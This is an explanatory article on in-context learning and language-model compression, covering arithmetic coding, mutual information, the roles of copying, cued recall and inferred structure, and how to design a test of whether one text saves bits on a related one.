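# Do language models use the information that pieces of data share? In-context learning and compression tests

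## What does it mean for a language model to compress data in context?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lossless compression means storing data in fewer bits so that a program can restore the original exactly, as a zip file does. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, by giving short codes to likely continuations and longer codes to unlikely ones. In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon used this link between prediction and compression to estimate how many bits of information a character of English carries, by having people guess the next character of English texts.

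When a language model's predictions are used to compress a document, the document usually takes fewer bits if a related one precedes it in the input. Suppose a journalist writes two reports on the same flood, one for a local newspaper the morning after and one for a magazine a week later. The model will very probably need fewer bits for the magazine report if the newspaper report is in its input. Its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are the same with or without the newspaper report, so the reduction has something to do with that report. The reason for the reduction is much less obvious. The magazine report may repeat phrases from the newspaper report, the model may have been trained on the magazine report, or the model may be using information that the two reports share.

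### From predictions to bits

*LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system for compressing English with a large language model. Its example is the phrase "My first attempt at writing a book". A model that uses the previous four words as context takes "My first attempt at" and ranks the candidates for the fifth word as "reading", "writing", "driving", "cooking" and so on. The correct word, "writing", is second, so the compressor records a 1, counting from 0. The window then moves along by one word, the model correctly ranks "a" first, and the compressor records a 0. With a good model, the text becomes a list of mostly zeros, which any ordinary compressor can shrink easily. A receiver with the same model can turn the ranks back into words.

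Ranks leave out some information, though. The top candidate has rank 0 whether its probability is 99% or 20%. Arithmetic coding, which most work on language models and compression relies on, uses the probabilities themselves. It represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1, which it finds by narrowing an interval once per token.

Suppose the magazine report opens "The river rose" and each word is one token. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible tokens in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability. If "The" comes first and has probability 1/2, it gets the lower half. The coder keeps that half and divides it again, using the model's probabilities for the token after "The". If "river" has probability 1/4 and the tokens before it in the order take up half the space, its share runs from 0.25 to 0.375. The coder then divides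 that interval, and "rose", with probability 1/2, gets the upper half.

| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Interval after this step | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1/2 |
| river | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 1/8 |
| rose | 1/2 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 1/16 |

The coder now picks the number with the shortest binary form in the last interval, which is 0.3125, or 0.0101 in binary, and sends the four bits 0101. The decoder runs the same model and repeats the same divisions. 0.3125 lies in the share of "The", so the decoder feeds "The" to the model. In the next division, the number lies in the share of "river", and the decoder continues this way until it reaches an agreed length or an end marker.

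The message takes four bits because the final interval's width is the product of the three probabilities, 1/16, and it takes about log₂ 16 = 4 bits to point to an interval that narrow. If putting the newspaper report before the message raises the probability of "river" from 1/4 to 1/2 and changes nothing else, the final width is 1/8 and the message takes three bits, one fewer than without the report.

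With exact arithmetic, the whole compressed message is within a bit or so of the ideal length, however long the message is, and rounding on a real computer adds a negligible amount (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023, *Language Modeling Is Compression*). Researchers therefore seldom need to write a compressed file. They run the model over the text and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns.

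### Code length, entropy and shared information

That sum is the code length. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

L(x) = −log₂ p(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns. Code length belongs to one text and one model. Entropy belongs to a source of texts: it is the average code length under the source's true probabilities, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and Shannon proved that no lossless code can do better on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

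A model never has the true probabilities. If the source follows p and the model uses q, the average code length is the cross-entropy, which Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, write as the entropy of p plus a penalty for the mismatch between p and q. Training a language model reduces this same quantity, so Delétang and colleagues call the usual training procedure a maximum-compression objective. A context can lower the entropy by making the next text more predictable, or it can reduce the mismatch by correcting the model's poor initial expectations.

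The mutual information between two variables, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Two fair coins that always land the same way have 1 bit of mutual information, and two independent coins have 0. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found a small but significant mutual information between single characters thousands of positions apart in web text. They also ran four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of text, and the code length per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context. Something in the distant context therefore helps, but an average over many texts cannot show whether it is a repeated phrase or a topic.

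The two flood reports are individual strings, not random variables, so the parallel measure for them is algorithmic mutual information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(B) is the length of the shortest program that outputs B, and K(B|A) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given A as input. The algorithmic mutual information of A and B is K(B) − K(B|A), up to small terms. No program can compute it in general, so in practice it has to be estimated with a real compressor. In a toy example from Hurwitz and colleagues, "ababa" and "babab" take 4 bytes each alone but 5 bytes together, which saves 3 bytes. The less similar strings "ababa" and "abcefg" take 4 and 5 bytes alone and 8 together, which saves 1 byte.

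### Knowledge in the weights and adaptation to the input

A language model is unusually large for a compressor. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia in pieces of 2,048 bytes, and reduced it to 8.3% of its original size. A receiver without the model would also need the weights, and including them raises the figure to 14,008%. Chinchilla's training data also contained Wikipedia. A low code length alone is therefore weak evidence about what a model does with its input, because much of the information may already have been in the weights.

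Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, describe two places where a pretrained model can hold new data, the context and the weights. A model that gets the newspaper report as input holds it in temporary internal states, which it recomputes on each run, while a model that trains further on the report stores it in its weights. Compression systems differ in which of the two they use. LLMZip and Chinchilla are "offline" compressors, which are trained once, on other data, and then keep the same weights for every text. Any improvement as such a model moves through a document must therefore come from the document. Delétang and colleagues observed this improvement directly, finding that the compression rate mostly dropped quickly along each 2,048-byte sequence.

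Online compressors train while they compress. NNCP, for example, starts with a network that contains no information about the file. It predicts each symbol, encodes it and then updates the weights, and the decoder makes identical updates. These compressors do very well when the program's size is counted as part of the compressed size. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, the record for a gigabyte of Wikipedia on the Large Text Compression Benchmark was about 97 megabytes as of September 2026, compared with 323 for gzip.

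Prequential code length applies to both kinds. It is the total number of bits used when a predictor codes each item in a sequence after learning only from the items before it. NNCP learns by changing its weights. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that in a frozen language model, the weights act as the learning algorithm and the activations, the network's temporary internal values, encode what it has learned so far. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, liken this to universal compression, the older study of compressors that adapt to a source without knowing its statistics in advance.

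Such adaptation is usually called in-context learning, a term with a narrow and a broad sense. Traditionally, it meant showing a model a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) recounts. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, cites an argument that the term should cover any setting in which context lowers prediction loss. A compression test requires this broad sense. But a model that only repeats a sentence from earlier in its input also meets the broad definition, so evidence of in-context learning does not by itself prove that the model uses shared structure.

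### Three explanations of a saving

The hypothesis at issue is narrower. Take a language model with fixed weights and two texts, A and B, that share a rule, a fact, a vocabulary or some other structure without sharing wording. The hypothesis is that the model needs fewer bits for B after A than after an unrelated text of the same length and kind, that this holds even if B was never in its training data, and that it holds because the model's predictions for B draw on what the texts share. The comparison with an unrelated text is there for a reason. Chlon and Huang prove that a context with no information about what follows can still save bits by correcting the model's expectations, for instance about format. (How to turn all this into a measurement is a matter for the test itself.)

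A model can also save bits simply by copying, which requires no understanding of floods or English. If the journalist pasted a paragraph from the newspaper report into the magazine report, a model can predict that paragraph by finding its earlier occurrence and repeating what came next. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads, which are components that look up earlier positions in the input. Some of these, called induction heads, find a previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Gzip saves bits on the pasted paragraph in much the same way, by searching for earlier occurrences of the same strings.

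With cued recall, the context prompts the model to recall text it has memorised, so most of the saved bits come from the weights. Suppose that both reports were online before the model's training and that the model memorised the magazine report. Presented alone, its opening might be too ordinary to trigger recall, and the first few sentences would take nearly as many bits to encode as if the model had not memorised them. With the newspaper report in front, the river, the date and the byline may be enough for the model to predict the memorised text from its first line. Memorisation in this sense is different from general competence. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) separates what a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025)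 counts a training string as memorised when the model predicts it better than learning the language alone would allow.

A model can also infer structure that the two texts share. The newspaper report (text A) mentions that the council closed the mill bridge, and the magazine report describes farmers driving an hour to reach their own fields. No phrase recurs, but the closure makes the detour more likely. The journalist's habits, such as preferring metres to feet or opening with the weather, carry over as well. Inference also depends on the weights, since a model has to know from training that people drive around closed bridges. It differs from recall because the particulars of this flood come from text A.

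The borders between the three kinds are not perfectly sharp. Suppose an engineer's unusual surname appears in both reports, but in unrelated sentences. Once the name has begun, a model can easily repeat its later letters, but predicting that the engineer would be mentioned at that point takes more than matching strings. One saving can easily contain bits of all three kinds, at different tokens, so it is useful to ask how many there are of each.

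### Memorising or learning in context?

LLMZip shows how hard it is to tell from the total compressed size whether a model relied on the context or on what it learned in training. Valmeekam and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on ten batches of 100,000 tokens from text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, and reached 0.71 bits per character. The best conventional result they could find for text8 was 1.2. They noted that their result might be optimistic because LLaMA's training data appeared to include Wikipedia, so they also tested a book that Project Gutenberg had released on May 25, 2023. The book compressed to 0.84 bits per character.

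That figure is still excellent, and it suggests that the model probably didn't get most of the gain by memorising text8 wholesale. But the gap of 0.13 bits doesn't measure how much memory contributed, because the book and the encyclopedia also differ in style. The model may also have seen the book in training, since Project Gutenberg mostly republishes old books, whose text may have been online elsewhere for years. Compression also improved when the model could see more preceding tokens, which shows that it used the context but not how.

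Two years later, Chao Tian, an information theorist in the same department at Texas A&M University, cited LLMZip's large improvement and asked how it came about: "In-weight learning (memorizing) or in-context learning?" The question appears in his slides, *Transformers Learn Variable-Order Markov Chains In-context* (Tian, 2025), for an invited talk listed for June 26, 2025, in the Learn to Compress & Compress to Learn Workshop's *Schedule* (2025). Tian then turns from English to artificial sources for which theorists know the best possible compressor, so that he can compare a model against it.

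Tian's question concerns the total code length of a text. Comparing text B's code length with and without text A in context removes part of the difficulty, because the same weights produce both code lengths and general knowledge of English lowers both. The difference can still come from cued recall, since text A changes which memorised text the model's predictions follow. It can also come from copying, which Tian's two options would class as in-context learning.

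Work on fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) matches the three explanations more closely. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on tasks such as translation, with worked examples in the input, and built a separate test for each behaviour. To measure reliance on the weights, they checked how closely a model's answer with random examples resembled its answer with none. To measure genuine use of context, they added a paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation to the examples, and checked whether the output followed the examples most similar to the test sentence. To measure blind copying, they shuffled the translations so that the paraphrase was paired with a wrong one. A model that relies on similarity should reproduce that wrong translation, while one that copies blindly may reproduce any of the others.

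The three scores moved separately. Models trained with random examples used context steadily less, while models trained with closely similar examples learned less in their weights and copied more. The behaviours are therefore distinct enough to measure one by one, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, the probes compare finished outputs rather than bits, and their "in-weights" score measures skill at a task, whereas cued recall concerns one memorised text.

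## Why would a next-token predictor use information shared between its inputs?

Comparing related texts, such as two flood reports, can help a language model predict the next token, even though its training objective doesn't explicitly require the comparison. If related texts often occur together in the training data, a model that ignores the first will have a higher loss on the second than it needs to. Theorists have proved exact versions of this for an ideal predictor. Their results also show how many bits a shared rule can save, which is sometimes surprisingly few.

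### The fall in loss along a text

A model's loss at a position is the code length of the token there, averaged over many texts. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, work out what this loss would be if training succeeded completely. The model's probabilities would then match the true distribution of its training data, and its loss at position t would be the conditional entropy

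hₜ = H(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁),

where Xₜ is the token at position t.

Now suppose that the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position. Without context, the fiftieth token is then exactly as hard to predict as the first, so H(Xₜ) = H(X₁) = h₁. The fall in loss between position 1 and position t is therefore

h₁ − hₜ = H(Xₜ) − H(Xₜ | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁) = I(Xₜ; X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁),

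which is the mutual information between the token and everything before it. An ideal predictor uses all of this information. If a model left some of it unused, its loss would be above hₜ, and better training could lower it.

As the context grows, hₜ settles towards a floor h, the entropy rate, which is the unpredictability that remains however much text has come before. Early tokens cost more than h. Over the first L positions, the excess adds up to

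Σ (hₜ − h) = I(first L tokens; all later tokens).

So the extra bits that a predictor spends at the start of a text equal the information that the start holds about the rest. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, give a short derivation. Let S(n) be the entropy of n consecutive tokens. The information that n tokens hold about the next m tokens is

I = S(n) + S(m) − S(n + m),

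the cost of coding the two stretches separately minus the cost of coding them together. Each S contains a part proportional to its length, and these parts cancel. As m grows without limit, only S(n) − nh is left, which is the summed excess. If text A is the first stretch and text B the second, the same formula gives the average saving on B.

Riechers and colleagues checked the theory on artificial sources simple enough for them to calculate hₜ exactly. For flips of a coin with known bias, context is useless and the curve is flat. For a source that never produces two 1s in a row, the loss drops after one token and then stays level. For a source that always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s, the curve falls gradually, because a predictor may have to look back a long way to know whether the current run of 1s is odd or even. The researchers trained small transformers on each source, and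 during training the loss at each position converged to the calculated curve. These networks had two layers and a context of 100 tokens, so they were much simpler than language models, but matching a curve calculated in advance is still much better evidence for the theory than a falling loss alone.

### Why a mixture of sources matters

In these examples, a model can learn little from context because the source is always the same and the weights can store its rule. Context is far more informative when the training data mixes many sources and each text comes from just one of them. Riechers and colleagues call such data non-ergodic, meaning that the statistics of one text don't represent those of the whole collection. Internet text is clearly like this. A document's language, genre, author and subject mostly stay the same until it ends, so every token is evidence about the tokens still to come.

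Their simplest illustration uses two sources that produce the same filler words. In one, "Mr." is always followed by "Wonka", and in the other by "Dursley". Each source supplies half of the training sequences. An ideal predictor needs one bit to encode the first name, since both are equally likely, and almost no bits for each later one. The trained transformer was likewise highly uncertain about the first name and highly confident about later ones.

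How much there is to learn depends on how many unknowns the texts share. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion binary digits, in which neighbouring digits influence each other. In the first chain, the strength of the influence never changed, and the information the past held about the future stopped growing after a short stretch of digits. In the second, they redrew the strength at random every 400,000 digits. The information grew with the logarithm of the length observed, because a longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current strength. In the third, they redrew a set of influences between digits at different distances, and the information grew faster, as a power of the length.

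For a rule with K unknown numbers, they derive a growth of (K/2) log₂ n bits after n observations. They also mention hints that language belongs with the third chain, where longer texts keep containing new things to learn. Scheibner and colleagues found that code length was still falling after 10,000 characters, which is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

### Inferring the source

In 2021, it was unclear why GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples when nobody had trained it to do so. If its input was "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gave the highest probability to "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the model infers a hidden "concept" that produced its input. Biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation,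 so a model that predicts biographies well has to infer from the first sentences that the text is a biography. It can then infer the concept behind a list of examples in the same way.

Such lists are strange texts, because real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor still arrives at the best answer as examples accumulate, provided each example contains more evidence for the right concept than the jumps contain against it. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

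They then trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a source that emits tokens as it moves between unobserved states. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The mixture of concepts was essential, at least in this setting. Extra examples made no difference when the researchers trained a transformer on only one concept, and training on random data that contained every possible transition between tokens didn't work either.

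*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives the general form of the argument. Suppose that each text comes from one of several sources μ, and that source μ has a prior weight w(μ), its share of the training data. The ideal prediction is a weighted average,

ξ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ wₜ(μ) μ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the posterior weight wₜ(μ) is proportional to w(μ) times the probability that μ gives to the text so far. For example, take two equally common coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. The first prediction for heads is 0.7. After three heads in a row, the biased coin has a weight of 0.85 and the prediction rises to 0.84.

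The average gives any text at least w(μ) times the probability that its true source μ gives it. Its code for the text is therefore at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits longer than the code of a predictor that knew the source from the start. With 1,024 equally common sources, the difference is at most 10 bits, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million.

A predictor that codes A and B separately has to use bits to identify their source twice. If it codes B after A, it has already mostly identified the source, so it needs fewer bits for B. Rare facts save the most bits. If only one text in a million came from a town with a closed mill bridge, establishing the closure would take about 20 bits, and a newspaper report that mentions it could save up to that many on the magazine report.

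Next-token training pushes a network towards the weighted average without anyone programming it in, because, of all possible predictors, the average has the lowest expected loss on the mixture. According to the review, reaching it also requires that the network can represent the average and that training finds it. Small networks have come very close to the average on some artificial sources.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, separate what a model can learn in training from what it must learn from each document. For M training documents of T tokens each, they split the ideal predictor's average loss per token into three terms:

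loss = irreducible error + I(all documents; ψ)/(MT) + I(one document; θ | ψ)/T.

Here, ψ stands for what all documents have in common, such as grammar, and θ for what is particular to one document. The irreducible error would remain even if ψ and θ were both known. The error from having to learn ψ is averaged over the whole training set, so it becomes tiny. The error from having to learn θ is averaged over a single document, because no other document contains information about θ beyond what is in ψ. For a mixture of N sources, this error is at most log(N)/T once training has covered enough documents. In a well-trained model, it is the only one of the three errors that a related text can reduce much.

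### Next-token loss as a measure of learning speed

Elmoznino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using prequential code length, without assuming a particular prior. One way to compress a dataset is to describe a model of it and then encode the data with that model. A very simple model predicts badly and a very elaborate one takes too many bits to describe, so the best model is somewhere in between. However, nobody can compute the shortest description of a model.

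Prequential coding avoids this problem because the predictor learns as it codes, so the code doesn't need to include a description of the model. The predictor can learn a simple regularity from a few items, so the loss drops early and the total code length stays small. If the regularity is complicated, learning it takes more items, and the extra bits used in the meantime are in effect a measure of its complexity. The total code length is exactly the usual training loss summed along the sequence. Training on many different sequences therefore favours weights that learn quickly from context.

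Elmoznino and colleagues tested whether this matters by training transformers on thousands of small artificial problems. Some of the transformers were ordinary next-item predictors. The others, the controls, learned to predict items already in their context, so they were trained to fit old data rather than predict new data. The problems included straight-line fits, sums of sine waves and a version of Mastermind in which the model must infer a secret eight-digit code from guesses and their scores. The next-item predictors did better on new data in every task when contexts were short, but the two kinds did equally well when contexts were long. In a separate test on noisy curves, the controls fitted wiggly, high-degree polynomials through the noise, while the next-item predictors stayed closer to the true curve.

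Elmoznino and colleagues also trained a fresh network on each problem by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. In-context learning did better when data was scarce, but on Mastermind the fresh networks did better once there was plenty. The in-context learner was underfitting, meaning that it failed to extract all the information in its context. The researchers point out that it gets only one pass through the network to learn from the data, while gradient descent can continue for as long as needed. Results also depended on architecture. One transformer design did far better on Mastermind than the others, and state-space models, which compress the past into a fixed-size memory, beat that design on sequences from hidden Markov models.

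They also gave Mastermind to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and explained the rules in its prompt. It had a higher code length than the small specialised transformers, and even than a baseline that ignored the guesses and only counted how often each score had occurred. They told GPT-4o to answer with only two digits, so it couldn't work through the problem first, and newer models might well do better. But the result shows that broad training doesn't guarantee good compression on an unfamiliar task.

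### How much a shared coin saves

An ideal predictor may also save very little because two texts share very little. Suppose text A records 1,000 flips of a coin and text B records 1,000 more flips of the same coin. The coin's probability of heads, p, is unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The texts share only p.

Averaging over every possible p, the probability of a particular sequence of n flips with k heads is

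∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/[(n + 1) C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among n flips. Every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, so the average code length is

S(n) = log₂(n + 1) + [1/(n + 1)] Σ log₂ C(n, k),

with the sum running over k from 0 to n. This gives S(1000) ≈ 725.73 bits and S(2000) ≈ 1,447.58 bits. By the formula from Bialek and colleagues, text A saves

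2 × 725.73 − 1,447.58 ≈ 3.9 bits

on text B, about half a percent of its length.

For large n, S(n) is close to 0.721n + ½ log₂ n − 0.60. The first term comes from the randomness of the flips, which no amount of context can remove. The remaining terms come from having to learn p.

| | Randomness of the flips | Cost of learning p | Total bits for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 721.35 | 4.38 | 725.73 |
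| B after A | 721.35 | 0.50 | 721.85 |

So the predictor has used A almost perfectly. It could gain very little, because the shared rule is one number, p, and 1,000 flips determine it only roughly. The error in an estimate of p from n flips shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so learning one more binary digit of p takes four times as many flips.

The loss at each position gives the same answer. Riechers and colleagues show that after a large number n of flips, the loss on the next flip exceeds its floor by about 1/(2n) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). This is the rate at which ½ log₂ n grows, converted from bits to nats. Adding up the excess from flip 1,001 to flip 2,000 gives ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats, or the 0.50 bits in the table. When B comes first, its total includes the early flips, where the excess loss is largest.

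They also trained transformers on mixtures of coins with evenly spaced biases, and the loss followed the predicted curves. On a fair coin, the loss rose before it fell, as the theory predicts, because a first flip of heads makes a bias towards heads more probable. With a uniform prior, that flip raises the predicted probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected loss on the next flip of a fair coin from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. Context lowers an ideal predictor's loss on average, but it can raise the loss on a particular text.

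The saving is much larger when the texts share more structure. If each text instead contains ten flips of each of 100 different coins, and both texts use the same coins in the same order, the same calculation gives a saving of about 81 bits out of 845, or nearly 10%. If B is an exact copy of A's flips, a predictor that allows for copying can save almost all of the 726 bits. A predictor can therefore save many bits without deep inference, or very few even when it has inferred everything the texts share.

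### How far the argument reaches

These results cover only data like the training data. The theory sets no limit on how badly a network can do on other data. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes transformers that predicted sequences of 256 symbols almost perfectly but failed badly on sequences of 1,024 from the same kind of source. When Xie and colleagues tested a transformer on five new concepts, in-context learning failed.

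Large models seem to be more flexible than that. A Stanford AI Lab post on the work of Xie and colleagues describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model already has, but it also mentions a result that is hard to explain this way. GPT-3 was almost perfect at an invented task that involved labelling sports as animals and vegetables as sports, which it had presumably never seen in training. The post suggests that a model might build new concepts by combining familiar operations, such as swapping labels, but doesn't settle whether this happens.

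How developers arranged the training data also matters when the inputs are two separate documents. If they had always joined unrelated documents, the ideal predictor for that data would ignore the previous document whenever a new one began. The argument needs training sequences in which neighbouring passages share information. Passages within a single document usually do, but it is an assumption that a model trained on them will also use information shared between two documents placed side by side.

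Even where the theory applies, it doesn't identify the mechanism. Riechers and colleagues repeated the Wonka and Dursley experiment with a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and has no attention heads, so it cannot form induction heads. Its loss was nearly the same as the transformer's at every position. Models with equal average loss can also differ in how well they use their context. Xie and colleagues trained a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer that had the same loss on held-out training-style text, but their accuracy with examples was 81% and 85%, respectively.

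Copying and cued recall fit the Bayesian formula as well as inferring a rule does. One source in the mixture can be "B repeats A". Another can be a source that gives nearly all of its probability to one memorised article, and the newspaper report may raise that source's weight. The theory therefore predicts that context will save bits, but not whether the saving will come from copying, recall or inferring a rule.

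Real models may not behave like the ideal predictor. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how the probability of a correct answer should rise with the number of examples if a model uses Bayes' rule to update the weight each source gets in the average (these weights are not the network's parameters). They compared it with three curves that were not derived from Bayes' rule. On small transformers trained on data like that of Xie and colleagues, they fitted each formula to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest. For seven real models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the whole curve. The errors below are relative to the average probability, and lower is better.

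| Formula | Error in predicting the rest, small transformers | Average error of fit, real models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian formula clearly predicts best on the artificial data, where the true sources really are a mixture. On real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models behave in a way compatible with Bayesian inference, but say they haven't proved that the behaviour is Bayesian. In other tests, large models broke a condition that exact Bayesian inference must meet.

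## What compression test would show that a model uses shared information?

The number of bits that text A saves on text B is the number a language model needs to encode B alone minus the number it needs to encode B after A. This saving is harder to interpret than to compute. It may come from copying, cued recall or an inferred rule, and if the model predicts the start of B badly without A, any context will look useful. Most of the test therefore consists of controls that each remove one possible cause.

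### Measuring the saving

To get L(B), run the model on B and add up the code lengths of its tokens. To get L(B|A), run the same model on A followed by B, and add up only the tokens of B. The context saving is

L(B) − L(B|A) = log₂ [q(B|A) / q(B)],

where q is the probability that the model assigns. Because each code length is a sum over tokens, the saving is too. The share of token bₜ is

gₜ = log₂ q(bₜ | A, b₁, …, bₜ₋₁) − log₂ q(bₜ | b₁, …, bₜ₋₁),

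which is negative wherever A made the actual token less probable. These token-by-token savings are the most useful part of the measurement, since they show where in B the bits went.

The closest published version of this test is a plagiarism detector. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three frozen models of about 8 billion parameters to measure how much shorter the code for a suspicious document (B) becomes when a suspected source (A) precedes it. A tokenizer may split the text differently where A and B meet, and then the runs with and without A score different tokens. Guo and colleagues therefore search the combined sequence for the exact tokens of B and stop with an error if they don't find them. Both texts also have to fit in the model's context, because any part of A that is cut off can't shorten the code for B.

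### Compressing files together

People were doing something similar with ordinary compressors long before large language models. If C(x) is the compressed size of file x, and xy is x followed by y, then C(xy) − C(x) is the extra space that y takes up after x. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turned this into a measure of similarity. They divided by the size of the larger compressed file, because 9,000 differing bases make two genomes of 18,000 bases very different but hardly matter in two genomes of three billion. The result is the normalised compression distance:

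NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

This distance is near 0 for files that are almost the same and near 1 for files that share nothing the compressor can use. For the earlier strings "ababa" and "babab", it is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25, and for "ababa" and "abcefg", (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used only such distances to build a family tree of 24 species that agreed with the biologists' tree, and to sort music into genres with few errors.

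The proof that the distance behaves like a proper measure of similarity requires a "normal" compressor, which has four properties to within an error that grows with the logarithm of the file length. A language model is guaranteed to have only one of these properties.

| Property | Condition | Does a language model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency | C(xx) = C(x) | Only roughly. At 99% confidence per token, a second copy of 10,000 tokens still costs about 145 bits. |
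| Monotonicity | C(xy) ≥ C(x) | Yes, because no text has a negative code length. |
| Symmetry | C(xy) = C(yx) | Not necessarily. Nothing forces the predictions of B from A to agree with those of A from B. |
| Distributivity | C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz) | Not necessarily. |

Real compressors don't always meet these conditions either. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* calls them an idealisation, and *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) raises the question of whether existing compressors meet them on large files. Gzip, for instance, looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it can't use the start of a long file x when it compresses y. *Few-Shot Non-Parametric Learning with Deep Latent Variable Model* (2022) checked all four conditions on a neural compressor for images of handwritten digits and reported that monotonicity, symmetry and distributivity held.

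Ferbus-Zanda (2010), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, questions the use of C(xy) − C(x) as the number of bits needed to encode y given x. This use assumes that the compressor processes x first and then skips whatever y has in common with it, but it is unclear how the compressor would detect where x ends. A next-token predictor avoids this problem because the probability of A followed by B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so L(AB) − L(A) is exactly L(B|A).

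Another difficulty does carry over to language models. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi warn that the distance reflects whatever feature dominates the similarity between two files, which may not be the one the researcher had in mind. Russian literary works grouped by author in the original but partly by translator in English translation. Better compression doesn't remove this difficulty, and Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024) found in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* that distances computed with language models did not reliably classify texts better than those computed with gzip. A saving on B shows that A contained something useful, but we need further measurements to find out what.

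### Why the saving is not the mutual information

It is tempting to read the average saving as the mutual information between A and B. It would be, if the model's probabilities were the true ones. Let D stand for the divergence of the model's distribution q from the true distribution p, which is the mismatch penalty in the cross-entropy. Then, on average,

L(B) = H(B) + D(B),

L(B|A) = H(B|A) + D(B|A),

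and subtracting the second line from the first gives

average saving = I(A;B) + D(B) − D(B|A).

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, use this formula to estimate how much information one half of a passage holds about the other. D(B), the number of bits the model wastes when it encodes B without A, increases the saving, while the other error term, the number it wastes on B after A, reduces it. Suppose that A and B share 10 bits of information, and that the model wastes 30 bits on B alone but only 5 after A. The saving is then 10 + 30 − 5 = 35 bits, although the texts share only 10.

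One cause of cold starts is a special token that many models have at the beginning of every input. After this token, the models assign higher probability to text that opens a document, and so a text B that begins mid-sentence gets a low probability. Chen and colleagues corrected for this in B's first two tokens by combining the model's estimate, weighted at one fifth, with an estimate based on how often pairs of tokens occur in the data. The correction mattered mainly for short passages.

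D(B|A) is the penalty for failing to use A fully, and it makes the saving too small. It probably grows with length, because a longer A contains more information that a model can fail to use. Chen and colleagues therefore expect their estimates to be too high for short passages and too low for long ones. They also ran Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 Base on the same collection of old books as the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and both gave lower estimates at long lengths. Since the books were the same, the difference comes from the models.

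If the true entropy of B is known, using it in place of L(B) removes the cold start. The saving is then I(A;B) − D(B|A), which can't exceed the mutual information, so it can understate but not overstate how much information the model used. *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on choosing worked examples for a prompt by code length, states this bound. Nobody knows the true entropy of a newspaper report, so the bound is mostly useful for artificial sources.

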